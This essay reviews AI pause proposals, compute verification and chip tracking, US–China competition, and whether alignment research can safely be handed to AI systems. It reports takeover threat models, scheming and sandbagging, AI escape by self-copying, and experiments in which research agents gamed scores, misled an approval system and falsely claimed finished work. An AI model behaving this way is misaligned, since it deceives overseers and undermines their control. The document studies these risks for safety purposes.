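One company could begin a pause without waiting for a law. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which the company stops its capabilities work but resumes if others do not follow, which limits how far it can fall behind. The company would move its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If human-level AI could take over, the product work could be a problem, because better products would put more copies of the company's models into more parts of the economy. This concern is minor while models are weak,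 but serious if the pause begins after human-level AI arrives.

### Verification and competition with China

Governments can only enforce limits they can check, and running copies of an AI may be easier to hide than training one. Training a large model currently requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, which usually means a large data centre. Copies that do separate jobs can run in many smaller places. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The rest would be far too little to keep up with the leading projects in training. But if the world's chips could run a hundred million human-level copies, the remaining 1 percent could still run a million.

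The draft treaty would make such a population expensive to assemble. With 160 copies on each group of 16 chips, a million copies would need 6,250 groups. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the total would be roughly $3 billion. Governments would have a good chance of noticing the purchases or the electricity use. But if the compute needed for each copy fell 2.5-fold a year, after five years the same population would need only about 64 groups, which would cost $32 million at the original price. The 16-chip limit would then do much less to prevent such a population, unless governments lowered it or slowed the research that reduces the compute each copy needs.

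Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to control both chips and research. Countries would track chips from the factory, search for existing ones with the help of intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and allow inspectors into data centres. They would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and use interviews and whistleblowers to look for violations. Aguirre adds that a chip can show its rough location by replying to a signed message. If the reply comes back within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light.

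These checks would not have to be very expensive. Plan A estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. But it would be harder to verify how chips are being used than where they are. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from running models. If human-level AI could take over, they would also need to know which model was running, in how many copies and with what permissions. Some of this would involve customers' private data and companies' secrets. A limit on the total compute used to run models would reveal less, but it would restrict harmless chatbots as tightly as dangerous agents.

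The usual objection to the United States acting alone is that China would catch up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might reach the American frontier about six months into an American pause. Amodei says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary and agrees that the American lead is far too short for it, but concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

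Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. This is more plausible if American companies stop publishing or leaking new methods, which is another reason to share Christiano's concern about security. China could still do its own research, so the effect might not last.

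China also has fewer good chips, which matters more if the danger depends on how many copies of an AI are running. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. This compares only two sites, so the gap between the countries may be different. But a site with 7 percent of the capacity can run only about 7 percent as many copies of the same model, even if somebody has stolen the best one. Export controls on chips could therefore slow scale-up in China more than they slow the spread of algorithms.

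Having more AI copies helps the United States only if the AIs remain loyal. If they are misaligned, the country with the most copies may be the first to cross the takeover threshold. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, but he thinks it more likely than not that AIs would under present conditions. This risk gives both governments a selfish reason to limit their own AIs, but only if they believe it is real.

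The United States and China would not have to trust each other completely. Kokotajlo compares this kind of cooperation to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials worked together constantly while Soviet spies stole secrets from the American atomic bomb project. But those allies had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them, and an AI that is waiting until it can win would give Washington and Beijing no such proof of a threat. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

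## Whether safety work can wait for more capable AI

If governments do not slow AI down, researchers may have very little time to learn how to align superintelligence. AI companies plan to build AI systems good enough to do alignment research and let them align their successors. But if human-level AI could take over, the systems good enough to help may already be dangerous in large numbers. Much of today's safety research may therefore be unable to wait for them, even if they would do it faster and better.

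### From Superalignment to the plans of 2026

OpenAI publicly adopted the plan in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to align superintelligence in stages. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

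In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, Cotra and the podcast host Rob Wiblin still discussed using AI for safety work as the plan of every major AI company. When AI starts to automate AI research, a company would move much of its AI labour from making models more capable to protecting people from them. Besides alignment research, the AIs could work on defences against biological and computer attacks, or help people make better collective decisions. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Anthropic gave a similar reason for its own work, writing that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace.

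Cotra is fairly optimistic that early AI systems could help control and align the next generation, which could then help with the one after that. She acknowledges that this plan sounds crazy, since it relies on the technology that causes the problem, but points out that people have often done this with other technologies. For example, cars helped criminals get away, and the police bought cars too.

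Cotra's main worries are time and willpower. She thinks superintelligence that nobody can control may arrive a year or less after AI research is automated. No company has said what fraction of its AI labour it would move to safety in that time, and competition would push it to move none. A company that ran a million human-level copies and gave 5 percent of them to safety would have the labour of about 210,000 people on it, while the other 950,000 copies could be making the next model more capable. OpenAI made the kind of numerical commitment that Cotra finds missing to its Superalignment team, but the team lasted less than a year.

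### The window in which AI can help safely

Carlsmith calls the period when the plan would be safest a "sweet spot". During this period, AIs are capable enough to transform safety work, but given the precautions people have taken, they could not disempower humanity even if they tried. They might still deceive people or do bad research, but human survival would not yet depend on their motives.

People will have this window to use AI for safety work only if AI can transform that work before it can take over. If it can take over first, every AI good enough to help is also a possible threat to humanity.

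Carlsmith expects that AIs capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. He notes that rogue AIs would probably have to solve the alignment problem eventually to keep control of their own successors. His expectation is plausible if takeover requires a single brilliant system, but much less clear if many less capable systems could take over together. A hundred million copies with the skills of ordinary professionals might overpower humanity even though none of them could match a leading alignment researcher. If alignment research depends on rare insight, assigning more copies to it might not help much.

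So if human-level AI could take over, AI may reach that point before it can do useful safety research. However, safety research probably needs far fewer copies than a takeover does. Ten thousand human-level copies would supply the labour of about 42,000 people, which is surely many times the number who now work full-time on alignment. It is disputed whether even a million copies inside one company, a hundred times as many, could take over. Ten thousand copies of a model might therefore be able to do useful safety research without being able to take over, while a hundred million copies of the same model might be able to take over.

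Restricting the number of copies or their access can widen the window in this way, and AIs could help by finding security flaws or watching for escaped systems. But the restrictions have to apply worldwide. If one company limits its model to ten thousand copies while a competitor runs a hundred million copies of a similar one, the first company's researchers are working in a world where AIs could already take over.

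The window also has to last long enough to be useful. A rough estimate is:

length of window = gap between the thresholds ÷ speed of progress

Suppose that, at today's pace, AI would take 24 months to go from being able to transform safety work to being able to take over. If automated research produced five years of progress in one year, that window would shrink to less than five months. If running more copies also lowered the capability needed for takeover, so that the gap was only six months of progress at today's pace, the window would last about five weeks, which is enough time to run a month-long experiment only once.

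Carlsmith also cautions that people might not know they were in the window, or might fail to get useful work out of AIs capable of it. He adds that the window may open at different times for different jobs. An AI might help governments negotiate or monitor an agreement before it could do excellent alignment research, so some safety work might benefit from AI even if alignment research had no window.

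After the window, people depend on AIs choosing not to take over. Carlsmith calls this period the "spicy zone". He thinks AIs could still do useful safety work then, but only if people had learned enough about shaping the AIs' motives, and kept learning as the AIs became more capable. He doubts that people could stay safe all the way to superintelligence just by restricting what AIs can do, because stopping superhuman strategies would require superhuman monitoring.

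### Research that people cannot check

Carlsmith considers three main objections to the plan. People may be unable to evaluate the AIs' work, the AIs may sabotage it, and doing the work may give the AIs dangerous opportunities. He takes all three seriously but doesn't think they justify giving up.

Carlsmith thinks some kinds of safety research are much harder to evaluate than others. Some work has a single number to improve, such as a test score. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers can test a hypothesis by experiment or check a proof. He is fairly optimistic about automating both. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. His examples of such fields are philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people have a much weaker record of agreeing on progress.

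He therefore suggests starting with experimental research. AIs could do a huge amount of it, including experiments on how to evaluate other AIs, and the results would help people automate conceptual research later. People can judge the work itself, with help from other AIs, or the process that produced it. They could judge the process by testing, for instance, whether an AI that does honest work on checkable tasks also does honest work elsewhere. He isn't sure how far AIs can help people judge the work itself. For example, helping average online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory seems hard to him.

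The same difficulty might also slow the automation of capabilities research. But capabilities researchers can often measure whether a model has improved, so Carlsmith expects the difficulty to slow their work less than safety work.

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that experiments make alignment research easy to check. Researchers can't offer an AI a real chance to take over, so they test substitutes, such as its honesty in a simulated situation. Someone then has to judge how relevant these results are to the real danger and combine them into an overall estimate. That estimate could be badly wrong even if every experiment is sound.

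They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but share an assumption nobody has noticed. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance the AI is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.01 percent. If the shared assumption means that together they count as only one paper, it falls to about 5 percent. A company could then think the risk was nearly 500 times lower than it was, even if no AI had lied.

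Human researchers also make mistakes of this kind, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research done by AIs. This is partly because training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an AI testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to that model that it was being tested. A reviewer would easily spot that file name, but models can pick up much subtler clues that a human reviewer would not think to check.

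This weakens Carlsmith's reply but doesn't defeat it, because people could still make the overall judgement themselves and let AIs run most of the experiments. But they would have to understand a huge body of work in the few weeks or months that the window might last.

### Sabotage and dangerous access

A scheming AI might sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas (known as sandbagging). Carlsmith sees three ways around this: scheming might not arise in the AIs people want to use, people might detect or prevent it, or they might get good work even from scheming AIs. He finds the last option quite scary and thinks it would probably need very strong checks on the research itself.

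The risk of sabotage is the objection least affected by the takeover threshold. Scheming AIs inside the window can't take over, but they can still secretly pass their aims to a successor that can. Hubinger has said this worries him more than a single new model becoming able to take over directly. He also said in late 2025 that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems. Human checking is reassuring while people can keep up, but much of the plan's appeal is that AIs would work far faster than people.

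The remaining objection is that AIs doing alignment research might also copy themselves to outside computers or manipulate the people they work with. The research requires chips and access to powerful models, which an AI would also want if it planned to escape or interfere with its successor. Automated researchers could test and improve the precautions against this, and a company could give each copy only the access its experiment required. If the number of copies alone could make human-level AI dangerous, the company would also have to resist adding more whenever the research fell behind.

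Carlsmith has no clever answer to the more practical problems. Alignment is a young field, so AIs have few examples of good research to learn from and few experts to correct them. Even AIs that could do the work safely might not get enough time or compute. Once AIs match the best researchers, people could still check the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

### Whether the plan gets the order wrong

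Connor Leahy and his co-authors made a more basic objection in 2024. They argued that a plan that uses AIs to achieve alignment has its steps in the wrong order, because people must achieve alignment before they can use AIs safely and effectively for this work. In their view, such a plan "never pays the cost of alignment" because it assumes the problem gets solved without explaining how, except to say that unaligned AIs will help.

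Leahy's objection is a fair criticism of any plan that does not explain how people would come to trust the first AI researcher. But inside Carlsmith's window, an AI can be safe to use without being fully aligned, because it is too weak to take over. People need only enough honest work from it to make the next system more trustworthy. Leahy's objection therefore becomes stronger as the window shrinks. If human-level copies could take over before they could do much for safety, people would need to align them first.

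Carlsmith also argues for trying the plan even if the problem is easier than Leahy thinks. If people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an aligned AI researcher, which is no harder. They could then finish that work with its help, probably faster than they would alone. This argument is about how hard the two systems are to build, so it leaves open how many copies of the researcher people could safely run.

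The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's leaders think people cannot do either task at present. In early 2024, the institute said that Nate Soares and Yudkowsky believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and then have the smarter humans work on alignment. In *The Problem*, the institute's researchers say that building superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods would probably lead to human extinction.

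Enhanced humans have one clear advantage over AI in that they might start with human values. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement but worries that it would take longer than people can hold AI development back. The early takeover threshold makes this worse, because people would have to restrict human-level AI as well as superintelligence while they waited. Copying human minds into computers might be quicker with help from AI, but somebody could then run millions of copies of one person. The copies would probably share that person's faults, so a large population of them might need some of the same limits as AI.

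Patel reports that Christiano expects fixing flawed tests and building better graders to help with the next few generations of models. Christiano doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of working against a superintelligence, but the whole effort could still be likely to succeed. If three independent approaches each had a 40 percent chance, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one worked. But if they would all fail for the same reason, the chance would still be 40 percent, and people would also have to know which approach to trust. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's overall estimate as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go ahead as fast as they can.

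Waiting for AI to solve alignment is therefore a gamble, even if it is the best plan available. Its chance of success depends partly on how good AIs are at alignment research, and there is now some direct evidence about that.

### How well AI does alignment research

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment on a problem that resembles people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to train a model to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, using only the unreliable judgements of a much weaker model. A score of 0 meant the trained model did no better than the weaker one, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct judgements.

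Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another promising one failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects it used the model poorly, so the method might still work at that scale.

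The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether their score rose. On the programming task, the agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, instead of relying on the weak teacher or the student's own judgement. When the researchers tried to close these loopholes, the agents found others. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, which let them use the test to choose between methods. The score of 0.97 is impressive, but it probably overstates how well the method would do on new problems.

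*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a broader test run in August. It covered ten known failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and helping with harmful requests. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train these failures out of small open models. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip, and a team could continue for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

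The agents made progress on all ten failures. They closed 82 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on deception, but only 26 percent on telling users what they want to hear. Their leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the study's rates, five agents working that long would cost about $130, not counting the chips used for training, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise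 their ideas after seeing the results, whereas each team of agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best.

A smaller part of the study comes closer to the companies' plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it found a training set of only about 2,400 examples that closed 65 percent of the measured safety gap. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72 percent.

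However, the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training related to alignment, and the test covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. The two models were also close in ability. Hubinger agrees that having each model align a slightly more capable one is the main hope, but he worries that the gap between one model and the next will grow. Others have replied that whether the gap grows depends on how one measures ability, since the same progress can look exponential on one scale and steady on another.

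The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the result more exactly. The agents are good at fixing failures that people have already identified and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that a new or very rare failure may have no test, which would leave the agents with nothing to improve. They also expect research to slow when a failure appears only after days of work. A three-day experiment takes 144 times as long as a 30-minute one, which matters a great deal if the window lasts a few weeks.

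Chen's agents did about as well when they chose their own ideas as when they started from a person's. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents creating new tests instead of improving scores on existing ones, found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two results are fairly consistent, since AIs may need little guidance on how to improve a score once somebody has decided what to measure, but still seem to need people when deciding what is worth measuring.

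Current research agents also cannot reliably find where a hack has occurred, which is an important part of checking one another. *Aligning Autoresearch* showed this with a test called HackBench. Chen and colleagues did better with monitors built for their own experiment, which caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the system that approved its proposals. The agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so a determined schemer might have evaded the monitors much more often.

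Bowkis and colleagues point to a related weakness. When a programming task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of cases. Nobody knows whether the alignment of superintelligence can be solved in the time available. If it can't, people will need AIs that admit this, and current models are least reliable when a task can't be done.

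### What people should do first

The evidence suggests that some safety work can wait for better AI, and that AI is already capable enough for some of it. Which work people should do themselves depends on how much each kind would lose from delay.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord weighed reasons for working early against reasons for working late. The main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness, is that people see distant dangers poorly, so they may work on the wrong problem or on one that later tools would make easy. He thought specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

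Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner saves more effort. People who are trained early, and organisations that are improved early, have longer to use those gains. Recruiting people who recruit others can multiply the labour available, and Ord thought one early hour might produce a hundred later ones. Some research also has to happen in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last reason.

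Ord was writing when surveys of experts gave roughly human-level AI even odds of arriving by about 2040 or 2050, so he had 25 to 35 years in mind. A movement that grows by 20 percent a year becomes a hundred times larger in about 25 years, but only 1.7 times larger in three. People who expect human-level AI soon should therefore put less weight on growth than Ord did and more on specific research, because the danger is closer and they can see it more clearly. If AI could take over at an earlier stage, the balance shifts further toward specific research.

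*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. The reasons are that nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the later risks. The paper applies this to AI and suggests that people may be neglecting scenarios in which it comes soon, which may be unlikely but would leave no time to prepare later.

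A simple version of the model uses logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by the same amount. One more unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1 ÷ total work. Since the work helps only if the deadline it addresses turns out to be the real one, its relative value is:

value of one more unit = probability of the deadline ÷ total work expected by then

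Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that alignment must work by an early date, because human-level AI could take over, and a 70 percent chance that the deadline is later. Suppose also that people will have done 100 units of work by the early date and 1,000 by the later one. If we divide each probability by the work done by then, a unit aimed at the early case is worth 0.30 ÷ 100, or 0.003, and a unit aimed at the late case is worth 0.70 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0007. The unit aimed at the early case is worth about four times as much, even though that case is less likely.

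The answer is sensitive to what one assumes about the deadline and about help from AI:

| Assumption | Value of a unit for the early case | Value of a unit for the late case | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.003 | 0.0007 | Early, by about 4 times |
| The early deadline is only 5% likely | 0.0005 | 0.00095 | Late, by about 2 times |
| AIs add 1,000 units before the early deadline | 0.00027 | 0.00035 | Late, by about 1.3 times |
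| AIs add 9,000 units, all after the early deadline | 0.003 | 0.00007 | Early, by about 43 times |

With the original amounts of work, the early case is the better choice if its probability is above about 9 percent. The effect of AI labour on this choice depends on when it arrives. If AIs could do a great deal of safe research before human-level copies became able to take over, people would have less reason to concentrate on the early case. If most of that help came only afterwards, they would have more reason to do so, because the late case would have plenty of labour without their work. Carlsmith's window therefore matters for deciding what to work on now.

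Returns may also not be logarithmic. If solving the early problem took at least 500 units of work, adding one unit to 100 would achieve nothing, and people would do better to prepare for the later deadline or try to delay the early one. The early problem might also be harder. If each unit of work did less than about a quarter as much good on the early problem as on the later one, the advantage in the original example would disappear.

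In the model, only one of the deadlines applies, but a long takeoff could contain both. People would have to get through the years when human-level copies could take over, and then through the arrival of superintelligence. If they failed at the earlier problem, work on the later one would be worthless. If they had the same chance of getting through each, and the returns worked as before, a unit of work on the earlier problem would be worth ten times as much as a unit on the later one, because only a tenth as much work would have gone into it.

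The total amount of work is also hard to forecast. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* used a more detailed model and concluded that funders should probably spend more right away. It estimated that the money available to the effective altruism movement, a major source of AI safety funding, grew by about 37 percent a year between 2015 and 2021. It also named the FTX Foundation as an important funder, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation collapsed in November 2022.

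Fixing known failures that have good tests looks like the easiest safety work to leave to AI. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to deciding what AI agents should try to improve. Human researchers would then spend more time on vague problems and new tests. They could also build the security and monitoring that would keep the window open, since these must be in place before the AIs that need them arrive. Cotra similarly recommends doing inherently slow work before AI research speeds up.

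While AIs are still weak, people can also start testing whether research done by AIs is trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and checking whether they reach the right results. They also propose having one team of agents hide errors in a collection of papers while people, helped by other agents, try to find them. Because the researchers running the test would know where the errors were, they could measure how many the reviewers missed before relying on the same kind of review to judge a dangerous model.
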